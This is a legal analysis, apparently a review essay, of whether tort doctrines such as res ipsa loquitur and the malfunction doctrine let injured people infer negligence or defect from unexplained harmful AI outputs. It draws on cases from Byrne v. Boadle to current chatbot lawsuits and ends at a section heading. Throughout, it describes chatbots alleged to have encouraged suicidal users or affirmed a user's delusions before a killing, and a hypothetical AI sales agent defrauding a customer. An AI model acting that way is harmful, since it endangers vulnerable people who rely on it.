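# When a harmful AI output can count as evidence of a defect without a causal explanation

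## Two legal doctrines that infer fault from an unexplained accident

Res ipsa loquitur and the malfunction doctrine are rules of evidence in tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Each allows a court to infer carelessness or a product defect from the kind of accident, without proof of exactly what went wrong. Res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", applies in negligence cases, where the injured person (the plaintiff) has to show that the defendant was careless. The malfunction doctrine applies in product liability cases, where the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective. English judges gave res ipsa loquitur its name in 1863, in a case about a barrel of flour. American courts developed the malfunction doctrine from it during the twentieth century, in cases about bottles, cars and household appliances. Lawyers now ask whether either doctrine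 can cover harmful AI outputs that nobody can explain.

Suppose a man who has been talking to a chatbot for weeks writes that he is thinking of killing himself, and the chatbot encourages him, as several families have alleged in lawsuits. He dies. His family sues the developer, which trained and released the underlying model, and perhaps also the deployer, which built the model into a product and offered it to the public. The surviving transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but the developer's engineers rerun the conversation and study the model and still cannot say what inside it produced those words. The family has to prove carelessness or a defect, and nobody can identify either.

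When ordinary software does something dangerous, an engineer can in principle trace the behaviour to an instruction that a programmer got wrong. A trained model has no such instruction, because the developer writes a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Each output is calculated from a great many of those numbers at once, so an engineer can record every multiplication without learning why the model wrote a particular sentence. Most chatbots also pick their words partly at random, so the same conversation may go differently the next time.

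Even for ordinary software, a plaintiff does not always need to identify the faulty line of code. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argued that courts can infer fault in an automated system from circumstantial evidence, and that the detailed data logs of machines such as self-driving cars make this easier than most scholars supposed. A chat transcript is a log of that kind. It shows what the chatbot did, but not whether a careful developer's chatbot could have produced the same output, so the family would need the court to draw an inference on that point.

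### The falling barrel and the conditions of res ipsa loquitur

On 18 July 1863 Joseph Byrne was walking past Abel Boadle's shop in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell from the upper floor and hit him on the shoulder. *The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb, 2007) reconstructs the accident from law reports and newspapers. The barrel left Byrne helpless for a fortnight and lame for life, and he sued for £700. He could prove almost nothing about the cause. He did not remember being hit. A bystander saw the barrel hit him and did not think anyone was lowering it by rope, but was not certain. The trial judge dismissed the claim because he found no evidence of negligence, and Byrne took it to the Court of Exchequer in London.

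In the Court of Exchequer, Boadle's barrister argued that a plaintiff must bring affirmative proof, and that the facts were consistent with the utmost care. According to the report of *Byrne v. Boadle*, the presiding judge, Chief Baron Pollock, interrupted to say that "res ipsa loquitur" applied to some accidents, and that Byrne's seemed to be one of them. In his judgment, Pollock said that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that it would be "preposterous" to make the injured man call witnesses from the warehouse to prove it. The other three judges agreed, and the court entered a verdict for Byrne for the £50 in damages that the jury had assessed. Pollock conceded that many accidents raise no presumption of negligence, so later courts had to work out which ones do.

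In the United States the standard formulas come from the Restatements, summaries of the common law that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, publishes. They bind nobody until a court adopts them. Section 328D of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) allows the inference on three conditions:

- the event is of a kind that ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence;
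- the evidence sufficiently eliminates other responsible causes, including the conduct of the plaintiff and of third persons;
- the negligence that the event points to falls within the scope of the defendant's duty to the plaintiff.

The plaintiff mainly gains a finding of breach, meaning a failure to take the care that negligence law requires. Section 17 of the Restatement (Third) reduces the list to one sentence, which Twerski (2009) quotes in full in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*. The factfinder may infer negligence when accidents of that type ordinarily happen because a certain class of people has been careless, and the defendant is "the relevant member" of that class. Boadle fits this rule because barrels usually fall out of warehouses through their keepers' carelessness, and he kept the warehouse.

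Read literally, Section 328D requires only that the accident be rare without negligence, whereas Section 17 concerns what usually causes it. These tests can give different results. If careful people greatly outnumber careless ones, an accident that is rare among careful people can still come from a careful person more often than not. Courts have tended to consider what usually causes the accident, whichever text they apply. The California Supreme Court has refused the doctrine where there is no "balance of probabilities in favor of negligence", and in a later decision it also required that the defendant be "probably the one responsible".

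A judge or jury normally relies on everyday experience to infer what caused an accident. Where that experience is not enough, as in medicine, an expert may "bridge the gap", a phrase that New York Courts' evidence guide *Res Ipsa Loquitor* takes from case law. Hardly anyone has everyday experience of why language models go wrong, so the family in the chatbot case would probably depend on experts from the start.

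Older versions of the rule also required the defendant to have had exclusive control of the thing that did the harm. Boadle's barrel met that requirement easily. A bottle that explodes in a restaurant days after the bottler delivered it does not, and courts began to relax the requirement to cover such cases. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, Chief Justice Gibson (1944) held for the California Supreme Court that control at the time of the alleged negligent act was enough if the plaintiff proved that the bottle's condition had not changed since. Later that year, in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, Gibson wrote that the test had become the right of control, whether or not the defendant had exercised it. Illinois courts also apply the control requirement flexibly, and a duty to maintain or supervise the thing can satisfy it.

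Pennsylvania dropped the exclusive control requirement in a case about a three-year-old boy who lost part of a toe in a department store escalator. The store ran the escalator and Otis Elevator maintained it under contract, so neither had exclusive control. In *Gilbert v. Korvette's Inc*, Justice Roberts (1974) adopted § 328D and reasoned that exclusive control is only one way of ruling out other causes. The inference of fault could therefore apply to both the store and Otis.

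Twerski, one of the two drafters of the Restatement on product liability, wrote that it would be "an occasion for rejoicing" if § 17 had permanently eliminated the exclusive control requirement. But the requirement survives in California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines* (2025), under which jurors must decide whether the harm came from something that "only" the defendant controlled. A developer, a deployer and a user may all have shaped what a chatbot wrote, so a family's chances of winning could depend on which version of the rule the court applies.

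### From the exploding bottle to the malfunction doctrine

Product liability also began to separate from negligence in *Escola*. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when the fourth one broke in her hand and cut it deeply. Someone at the restaurant threw the pieces away, and at trial she said she could not show any specific act of negligence.

Gibson first concluded that the bottle was defective when it left the company's control, because sound, properly filled bottles do not ordinarily explode when handled with care, and the evidence suggested that nothing had damaged this one since delivery. The defect was either too much gas or a flaw in the glass. He then concluded that neither would ordinarily have been present if the company had taken care. The company controlled the filling, and an engineer from the glassmaker testified that the industry's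 tests for flaws, which put sample bottles under about nine times their normal pressure, were "pretty near" infallible. The more reliable the available tests were, the stronger the inference that an undetected flaw was due to carelessness.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop the second step. The company had offered evidence of considerable precautions, yet the jury could still find against it. Traynor thought this amounted to liability without negligence, and that the court should impose it openly. He reasoned that a manufacturer can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and that it can insure against the injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. The case history *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound* points out that res ipsa loquitur decided the case at every stage, but that the case is important almost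 wholly because of Traynor's opinion.

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts turned that opinion into a general rule in 1965. Anyone in the business of selling a product is liable for harm it causes if it was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care. A plaintiff no longer had to infer negligence from the defect, as Gibson had, but still had to infer the defect from the explosion. That remaining inference became the malfunction doctrine.

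Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) allows a factfinder to infer that a defect existing at the time of sale caused the harm, "without proof of a specific defect", if two conditions hold. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of a product defect, and it must not, in the particular case, have been solely the result of causes other than a defect existing at the time of sale. Judge Porter (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, quotes these conditions and notes that the plaintiff gets two inferences, that a defect caused the accident and that the defect was already there when the product left the manufacturer, while res ipsa loquitur gives one.

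The second condition defeats many claims. Millentine Coates said that the airbags of her Ford Explorer had gone off for no reason and caused her to crash into a hillside. Porter accepted this as some evidence of a defect, but the car was fourteen years old and had been through three owners, several accidents and many repairs, any of which might have introduced the defect. *A Broken Theory* (Beglinger, 2019) describes a patient whose surgical robot displayed error messages in the middle of an operation and then stopped working. The malfunction was not in doubt, but the patient lost because he had not eliminated what the court called "reasonable secondary causes", and the manufacturer had argued that there were many in such a complex procedure. A chatbot's developer could make the same argument, because the complexity that leaves a plaintiff without direct proof also allows the defendant to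 suggest other causes.

The doctrine infers a defect, and the law has more than one kind. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit depart from the product's intended design, such as a crack in a single bottle. A design defect is a flaw that every unit shares because the design itself is not reasonably safe.

Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. Section 2 of the product liability Restatement requires the plaintiff in a design case to show such an alternative. *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a CALI casebook chapter, describes this requirement as controversial. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014),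 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt that Restatement and allowed plaintiffs to use either test.

The malfunction doctrine avoids most of this. As the commentary *Restatement Third, Torts* explains, the doctrine lets a plaintiff establish a defect without identifying its type, and consumer expectations still matter under it, though the Restatement reduces their role elsewhere. This is a large part of the doctrine's appeal for AI cases. Copies of a model are normally identical, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all and looks like a matter of design. With an inference under § 3, a family would not have to propose a safer design, which would require saying what the developer should have done differently inside a system that the developer itself cannot explain.

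### What the inference does at trial

In a civil case, the plaintiff normally carries two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence for a jury, or a judge sitting without one, to consider an issue. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the factfinder of the claim. In most civil cases in common-law countries, this means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. According to Webb, courts and scholars have given res ipsa loquitur three different effects on these burdens.

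Suppose the family in the chatbot case has satisfied the doctrine's conditions. If the doctrine creates a permissive inference, the family has met its burden of production and the case goes to the jury. The jury may find the developer negligent but does not have to, even if the developer calls no witnesses.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the jury doesn't have that freedom and must find the developer negligent if the developer offers no rebuttal. If the developer does offer one, such as records of its pre-release safety tests, the family still has to persuade the jury.

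Reversing the burden of persuasion goes further, because the developer has to prove that it took care. If its test records leave the jury exactly undecided, the family wins, whereas it would have lost under an inference or a presumption.

Lawyers can find support for all three in *Byrne*. The summary at the head of the report gives Boadle the "onus of proving" that his negligence did not cause the accident, which sounds like a reversal. Baron Channell, one of the four judges, spoke of evidence that would entitle the plaintiff to a verdict if unanswered, which is closer to a presumption. Roberts, writing in 1974, saw only a common-sense appraisal of circumstantial evidence. The report mentions no evidence from Boadle about how the barrel fell, so the judges did not have to say who would win if the two sides' evidence balanced.

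Most American courts have since settled on the weakest effect, a permissive inference. According to Webb, the commentary to § 17 records that a majority of states treat res ipsa loquitur this way and a minority treat it as a rebuttable presumption, and does not mention a reversal. The choice can decide a case. In *Gilbert* the jury had found against Otis, and Roberts thought the evidence sufficient, but Otis got a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that the accident raised "a true rebuttable presumption" of its negligence. Section 3 is also permissive, since its wording is "may be inferred". For surgical robots, Beglinger proposed strengthening Section 3 with a rebuttable presumption that no reasonable secondary cause was at work. A presumption that an AI system is defective would therefore give a plaintiff more than either doctrine does in most of the United States.

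### Probability and access to evidence

During argument in *Byrne*, Baron Bramwell gave two reasons for allowing the inference. The first was probability. He said that accidents like this have a cause, "and in general that cause is negligence". The second was access to evidence. Byrne could not find out what had happened, while Boadle, who knew, "does not think fit to tell the jury". Both reasons supported the inference in Byrne's case, so nobody needed to separate them.

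In *Ybarra*, the plaintiff, Joseph Ybarra, had his appendix removed in 1939 and woke with pain near his right shoulder, which developed into paralysis and wasting of the muscles. A doctor who examined him later attributed the injury to pressure or strain between the shoulder and the neck. Somebody had probably been careless, since appendectomies do not ordinarily injure shoulders. But Ybarra had been unconscious, and when he sued several doctors and nurses, he could not say which of them had injured him or with what.

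Ybarra's case against any one defendant was weak as a matter of probability. Gibson let it go ahead against all of them, mainly because of who had access to the evidence. He quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who held that the rule draws its force from the chief evidence being accessible to the defendant but not to the injured person. Everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body, or the instruments that might have hurt him, bore a "burden of initial explanation". Gibson limited the holding to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious and under treatment, and declined to say how much further the reasoning might extend.

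If the doctrine exists because plaintiffs often lack access to the evidence, a court has reason to withhold it from a plaintiff who had access, as the court did in *Coates*. The Explorer had not burned or been scrapped. Coates's own expert had recommended taking apart the module that controls the airbags and testing one of its sensors, but nobody did either. Her lawyers argued that the module's failure to record the crash was the "functional equivalent of destruction" of the evidence. Porter disagreed, because Coates had remained "theoretically capable" of proving a specific defect, and the malfunction doctrine was not meant to fill a gap that a diligent inspection might have closed. Porter acknowledged that courts are split on the point. Porter was also predicting how the Supreme Court of the Virgin Islands would rule, so the decision does not bind courts elsewhere.

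It is still awkward for the chatbot case, because the accident does not destroy the model. A copy normally remains on someone's servers, and a court can order the developer to let the family's experts examine it. If "available for inspection" means that the experts can get access to the model, the reasoning in *Coates* would prevent most such families from using the malfunction doctrine. If it means that an inspection could reveal the defect, they can use the doctrine for as long as models remain opaque. Porter did not need to choose between these readings, because Coates had not run obvious tests.

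Opacity also weakens the argument from access. Bramwell assumed that Boadle knew how the barrel fell, but a developer may know no more than the family about why its model wrote what it wrote. The developer does have the model, the training data, the test records and the staff to run new tests. Being better placed to investigate may still justify asking it to go first, but that is a weaker reason than Bramwell's suspicion that the defendant was keeping quiet. The argument from probability depends on whether outputs like this one usually come from carelessness or a defect, rather than on who knows what, and both sides may lack the facts about AI development needed to settle that.

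### When somebody proves the cause

Both doctrines apply only when nobody has fully established what happened. In Twerski's account, res ipsa loquitur rests on a generalisation about a category of accidents, which a court uses because it cannot find out what happened in the individual case. If a witness had seen one of Boadle's men tie a bad knot, the jury would have judged that act directly, with no need to infer negligence from the accident. Proof of an innocent cause also removes the basis for an inference. Under the New Jersey Courts' model instructions, a defendant may win without a jury verdict if the evidence leaves "no doubt" that an outside agency for which it was not responsible caused the event.

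Cases with only partial evidence of the cause are harder. The commentary to § 17 gives the example of an airliner that crashes on the day of a large storm. Storms can produce wind shear, which can bring down a plane without anyone's negligence, and under the commentary, the jury could weigh that possibility against the inference of negligence. Twerski thought a judge should hesitate before sending such a case to the jury. He argued that a jury has no rational way to weigh a generalisation about plane crashes against hard evidence about this one, and that when the two conflict "the generalization should lose". In his view, the defendant need only cast serious doubt on whether the generalisation held at the time of the accident.

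*Escola* can be reconciled with the airline's case. Gibson left the company's evidence for the jury, but that evidence showed only that the bottler was careful in general and didn't identify anything else that might have broken that particular bottle. A developer that produced its safety-test records would be in the same position as the bottler, and could expect the inference to reach the jury. If the developer instead had hard evidence that something outside its responsibility had produced the output, it would be in the airline's position, and on Twerski's view might never face a jury at all. An explanation could also help the family. If researchers traced the chatbot's words to training data that any careful developer would have removed, the family would have direct proof of breach and would no longer need either doctrine.

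## The view that a flagrantly harmful output is evidence of negligence

The family in the chatbot case has a transcript but no account of what inside the model produced it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, argues that when an output is bad enough, the transcript should be enough evidence of carelessness to get a negligence claim to the jury. The article concerns foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many scholars want a stricter rule than negligence for AI, but Ramakrishnan would mostly keep negligence and add a version of the malfunction doctrine. The jury could then infer breach from a behavioural malfunction, Ramakrishnan's term for clearly wrong behaviour by a model.

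Ramakrishnan thinks that families in this position could win anyway. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, the developer's files probably contain some evidence of carelessness, and a plaintiff with enough time and money will probably find it. But the search is expensive and its outcome uncertain, which lowers the settlement a family can expect and may stop some families from suing. Ramakrishnan finds some early support for the view that families can win in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a federal judge in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a claim over a chatbot. This support is thin, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

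### From the malfunction to the inference

Suppose a model has a marked tendency to encourage suicidal users. If the developer knew before release that there was a serious risk of this, it released the model anyway. If it did not know, it probably failed to take some precaution that would have revealed the risk, such as testing the model on simulated conversations with people in distress. Either way, the developer looks careless, so Ramakrishnan treats the malfunction as powerful, though not conclusive, evidence of negligence.

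Both possibilities assume that the risk was "highly significant", and a single output may not show that. A developer might have tested thoroughly, found the behaviour extremely rare, and reasonably decided that the model's benefits justified releasing it. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very rare output will reach somebody. A chatbot's encouragement of one man over several weeks is better evidence of a serious tendency than one bad sentence, but the inference of negligence still depends on how often a careful developer's model would do the same.

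The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, illustrates the kind of evidence the inference would replace. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved up a model's launch to beat Google's Gemini by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. The complaint also alleges that chief executive Sam Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT told Raine more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, the family could get the question of breach to a jury without proving anything about the launch, and OpenAI could still present its own evidence to that jury.

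The inference would be permissive and cover only breach, so the plaintiff would still have to show the output caused the injury. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, which would shift the burden of persuasion to the defendant, but thinks the weaker one would remove most of the difficulty.

If malfunctions are such good evidence of negligence, a court could impose strict liability for them and reach much the same results. Ramakrishnan is open to doing this through product liability, but doubts it would cover enough cases. A model can cause harm without anyone having sold a product, while its developer is using it internally or after someone has stolen it.

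Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence because some AI accidents could bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might convince a jury that the company took reasonable care, which would save it from bankruptcy. An inference of breach preserves that incentive because the developer can still rebut it. Ramakrishnan accepts that plaintiffs might then uncover less about how developers behave, but does not think this justifies making an injured person pay for the investigation.

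### Two definitions of a behavioural malfunction

Courts could start with an intuitive idea of a malfunction, but Ramakrishnan thinks they may eventually need a more exact definition and offers two.

- A model malfunctions if it behaves much as a human agent might, and in a way that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it. The main examples are crimes and intentional torts, which are civil wrongs that people commit on purpose, such as fraud.
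- A model malfunctions if it violates a clear or concrete safety expectation that its users or third parties hold.

A court could adopt either or both. The first draws on proposals for "law-following AI". The second resembles the consumer-expectations test, but it also protects people who never used the model.

The chatbot that encourages a suicidal man meets both definitions. Deliberately encouraging suicide is a crime in California and in England, and nobody expects a chatbot to do it. The first definition is harder to apply because most crimes and intentional torts require intention, which no court has found in a language model. The court would have to consider what a person who wrote the same words would have intended, which would not be hard to determine after weeks of messages in which the man talked about killing himself.

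Ramakrishnan believes that both definitions also cover a case in which a chatbot confirms a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting to murder him, and he then kills her. A pending lawsuit against OpenAI makes similar allegations. The second definition easily covers such a case. The first fits it less well than Ramakrishnan suggests, because a friend who foolishly agrees with a paranoid man does not usually commit a crime or an intentional tort.

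In a borderline case, a user says he is writing a crime novel and asks whether an overdose of a common painkiller can be fatal. The chatbot correctly says that it can, and he later takes an overdose. A pharmacist who gave a novelist the same answer would not have committed a crime. Some people would expect a chatbot to refuse, while others would expect it to give a fact found in any medical reference book, so the answer violates no clear expectation. If the user had spent the previous hour describing his despair to the chatbot, the case would look much more like the flagrant one.

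Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a model gives a user information that helps him kill himself. Ramakrishnan writes that courts should perhaps set a high bar for such claims, because the same information has innocent uses, but that the developer should not be immune if it failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. A family making that argument can point to a specific failure, so it does not need to infer negligence from the harmful output.

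An ordinary factual error usually meets neither definition. Suppose a chatbot tells a cook that a dish will keep for ten days in the refrigerator when it is safe for only three, and the cook gets food poisoning. A person who honestly gave that advice would have committed no crime or intentional tort. The cook no doubt hoped for a correct answer, but Ramakrishnan acknowledges that foundation models remain unreliable in many respects, and most users have seen them make mistakes. If a deployer had sold the chatbot as a food-safety adviser, the cook would have a concrete expectation, but the deployer's marketing would have created it, so the inference might point to the deployer rather than the developer.

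The second definition therefore covers more outputs than the first, but it is harder to apply because what people expect depends on advertising and experience. Expectations might also fall as people get used to models behaving badly, and the doctrine would then cover fewer outputs just as it became more useful. The first definition is more stable because the criminal law changes slowly. Yet neither definition measures how often a careful developer's model would produce the output. A jury can see that encouraging suicide is terrible without knowing whether any developer can reliably prevent it. The torts scholar Mark Geistfeld also argues that a harmful output is not necessarily a malfunction.

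Proving breach is also not enough if the developer owed no duty of care. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a customer. Fraud is an intentional tort, so the agent's conduct meets the first definition, but the customer would probably still lose because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan proposes a separate reform, a duty to take care not to release agents that do what the criminal law and the intentional torts forbid. Without that reform, the malfunction doctrine would mainly help people who had suffered physical injury.

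### Why control is a poor guide, and experts are scarce

Ramakrishnan rejects the exclusive control requirement for foundation models because it does little to separate outputs that suggest negligence from outputs that do not. The developer trained the model that encouraged a suicide, but it also trained the model that got a storage time wrong. It controlled both outputs if training counts as control, and neither if the user's prompts deprive it of exclusive control.

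Ramakrishnan thinks Section 17 of the Restatement (Third) suits AI better because it concerns what usually causes a given type of accident. Judges would still need to know which outputs usually result from a developer's carelessness, and the two definitions are meant to identify them. The user's part in producing an output still matters even without the exclusive control requirement. If a user spends hours trying to trick a chatbot into saying something terrible, the inference that the developer was careless is weaker, whichever version of the rule the court applies.

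A plaintiff would normally fill such gaps with expert testimony, but Ramakrishnan expects suitable experts to be hard to find. Industry produced nearly three-quarters of the foundation models released in 2023, and much of the expertise is therefore inside the companies families want to sue. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities, and they make up much of the staff. Ramakrishnan suspects that many of them still own shares or options in their old employers, and notes that their organisations need the developers' permission to test their models.

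University researchers also face some of this pressure. Ramakrishnan quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who says that academics can refuse industry funding but still need acceptance from a research community whose agenda the technology companies set.

These are reasons to expect a shortage of experts, though Ramakrishnan gives no examples of plaintiffs who looked for one and failed to find one. If the shortage is real, a rule that lets the family reach the jury without an expert is valuable, especially if lawyers can predict when it will apply. It would help less at trial, because the developer can call its own engineers to explain how carefully they tested the model, and the family will want an expert who can tell the jury what the engineers left out.

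This proposal is also in some tension with the usual practice of letting experts help jurors with accidents outside their experience, because Ramakrishnan would let jurors draw the inference without that help, on a subject few of them understand. The proposal is most convincing where the danger was obvious and the precautions were well known, because jurors can then reason about the developer's choices much as they would about a warehouse keeper's. It is less convincing where only a specialist could say whether a precaution would have worked.

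### Accident records and clinical errors

Casey's earlier argument is that courts can infer fault from a robot's data logs. Its main example is a motorcyclist's claim over a collision with a self-driving car. Casey defines robots to include any software that behaves intelligently, so the argument also covers chatbots.

The argument works better for cars than for chatbots. Courts have judged human driving for over a century, so when a log shows a car moving into an occupied lane, they can compare that with what a careful driver would have done. The log may equally show that the motorcyclist was at fault. There is no general standard of careful conversation for judging a chat transcript, though Ramakrishnan's definitions provide one for some conversations, based on criminal law and settled expectations.

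Benjamin Bartlett has made a related argument for patients in England harmed by clinical AI that advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment. Bartlett first asks whom the patient could sue. Doctors should not ordinarily count as negligent for following the advice, because the system may be as accurate as a specialist and cannot give reasons they could check. Developers probably owe patients no duty of care, at least while their systems deal with doctors and not directly with patients. That leaves the hospital, which does owe patients a duty of care.

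To show that the hospital breached its duty, the patient needs a standard against which to judge the system's mistake. Bartlett argues that neither of the obvious standards, a competent doctor or another AI system, works. The system may detect patterns that no doctor can see and make mistakes that no doctor would make, so comparing it with a competent doctor is misleading. Two AI systems may each be right about 99% of patients but wrong about different ones, so the fact that another system would have diagnosed this patient correctly does not show that the hospital's system was substandard.

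Res ipsa loquitur offers a way round this, because the patient could leave it to the hospital to explain the harm. English courts have used the doctrine against hospitals. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health*, a man went into hospital to have two stiff fingers cured and came out with four stiff fingers and a useless hand. Lord Justice Denning thought this called for an explanation from the hospital.

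A missed tumour is still not in itself a sign of negligence if two equally careful hospitals can use equally accurate systems that miss different tumours. A more bizarre error would be a better sign of it. Bartlett describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The asthma patients in the historical data had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide who needed treatment would have a lot to explain, even if nobody yet knew what had caused the error.

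Bartlett himself cautions that res ipsa loquitur is primarily a tool of judicial discretion. English judges have disagreed about what it is, and some lawyers doubt that it is a doctrine at all. Bartlett therefore expects it to help mainly with the most serious and unjustifiable errors, and fears that it will prolong legal uncertainty and leave some patients without compensation. This uncertainty is also a problem for Ramakrishnan, who wants families to know in advance that they can reach a jury. If they have to guess how a particular judge will react to a transcript, the doctrine will do less to raise settlements or encourage people with good claims to sue.

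### What the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has said

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final legal statement on how English law applies to AI accidents, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior judge, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it. The statement does not bind judges, but in *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the drafters had avoided saying what the law should be.

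Lawyers' summaries of the final statement describe several ways of dealing with missing evidence, but Mandagere, Mishcon de Reya and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* do not mention res ipsa loquitur. The nearest equivalent is a principle that Mandagere calls "claimant benevolence". If the defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, a court will view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. A court might apply this principle to a company that should have recorded what went into its AI system but did not.

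Claimant benevolence would do little for the family in the chatbot case. Unlike res ipsa loquitur, which depends on the kind of accident that happened, it depends on the defendant having created the gap in the evidence. A developer that kept the transcript and a copy of the model may not have created one. The taskforce also discusses cases where science cannot establish the cause. In some of these, English courts have accepted proof that the defendant's breach materially increased the risk of injury. This too helps with causation, but the family would first have to prove a breach.

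The statement gives this view less support on breach. Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail. Ramakrishnan treats an appalling output as evidence against the developer, but on this approach the developer could defend itself by showing that the output was hard to predict. The two positions are compatible when a failure is both appalling and familiar. For example, after several lawsuits over suicides, a developer could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen that a chatbot might encourage suicide.

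The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents claimants' lawyers, commented on the draft in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). It warned that a law firm taking on an AI case would run a very large risk, because nobody knew how courts would treat gaps in the evidence, and that injured people would struggle to find a lawyer. It also asked who would be liable if a mental health chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves. Mandagere's summary of the final version partly answers this question. The developer of a foundation model may owe a duty of care if the harm was a foreseeable result of a foreseeable use, which Mandagere considers relevant to the Raine case.

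Patients may be in a stronger position than Bartlett expected. A hospital owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate, and A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. Clyde & Co is more cautious in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), and expects defendants to argue that a claim fails where a clinician reasonably relied on an output that turned out to be wrong. If that argument succeeds, the patient may have to claim against the developer or supplier instead. Even on A&O Shearman's more generous reading, the patient has to show that the tool was at fault, and a wrong diagnosis from a system that is usually right may not be enough.

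## The view that opacity should shift the burden of proof to the developer

Ramakrishnan's inference depends on how bad the output was. When an AI system misreads a scan or hiring software rejects an applicant, the patient or applicant usually has nothing that shocking to show a court. The output looks like an ordinary decision that may or may not have been wrong, and any evidence that could settle the question is on a company's servers. Some scholars and legislators therefore start from access to evidence, and argue that if a system is too opaque for the injured person to prove a defect, the company behind it should bear at least part of the burden of proof.

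### A presumption of malfunction

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, ask American judges to adopt a rebuttable presumption of malfunction for advanced, opaque AI systems used to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor would then have to explain how the system decides, because that party is best able to do so.

None of these conditions concerns the output. The malfunction doctrine applies to a car only if it does something that non-defective cars ordinarily don't do, but this presumption would cover a hiring system that sent a normal rejection. Hiller and Sewell defend the presumption partly on probability, because they regard certain forms of AI as biased. They also appeal to fairness, judicial efficiency and the need to decide cases in which the facts are unknown. They think "self-designed opacity" should not protect a company from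 review.

Hiller and Sewell apply the idea to employment discrimination. In US law, a hiring practice has a disparate impact if it screens out a protected group, such as older applicants, at a disproportionate rate, even if nobody intended that. Plaintiffs usually prove this with statistics about who applied and who passed the screening. A rejected applicant rarely has those statistics, but the vendor may have them for thousands of people. Hiller and Sewell argue that the presumption of malfunction leads to a second presumption, that the system has a disparate impact, which the vendor would also have to rebut.

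*Mobley v. Workday* shows how little evidence a rejected applicant may have. Derek Mobley applied to many employers that used Workday's screening software, and he alleges that it rejected him because of his race, age and disability. According to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the court let his disparate-impact claim proceed based on the "sheer number of rejections and the timing of those decisions", together with his allegations about the software. Mobley still has to prove the disparity, whereas under Hiller and Sewell's proposal a court would presume it unless Workday answered.

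A vendor could try to rebut the presumption by showing which facts about an applicant the software weighs. If nobody knows, the vendor could still offer evidence of the software's results. Suppose its records show that the software passed 20% of applicants over forty and 20% of those under forty, with similar qualifications in both groups. That would be strong evidence against a claim of age bias, even if nobody could explain a particular rejection. As with other rebuttable presumptions, the applicant would then still have to persuade the factfinder.

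This makes the proposal fairer to vendors than it may seem. Discrimination of this kind is a pattern across many decisions, which a company can measure without understanding the model. It is harder for a company to use averages to defend itself over a single conversation that ended in a suicide. It is also doubtful that the proposal covers the chatbot case, because a chatbot talking to a suicidal man is not making a decision about him as hiring software does about an applicant.

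The proposal would matter more in employment now than a few years ago. Chang (2026) reports that the federal agency for employment discrimination removed its guidance on AI hiring from its website in January 2025, and that an executive order that April directed agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement. Workday has argued that court rulings that relied on the agency's views cannot stand now that those views have been withdrawn. If agencies bring fewer cases, enforcement will depend more on private plaintiffs like Mobley, who have much weaker powers of investigation.

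### A chatbot death under the EU directive

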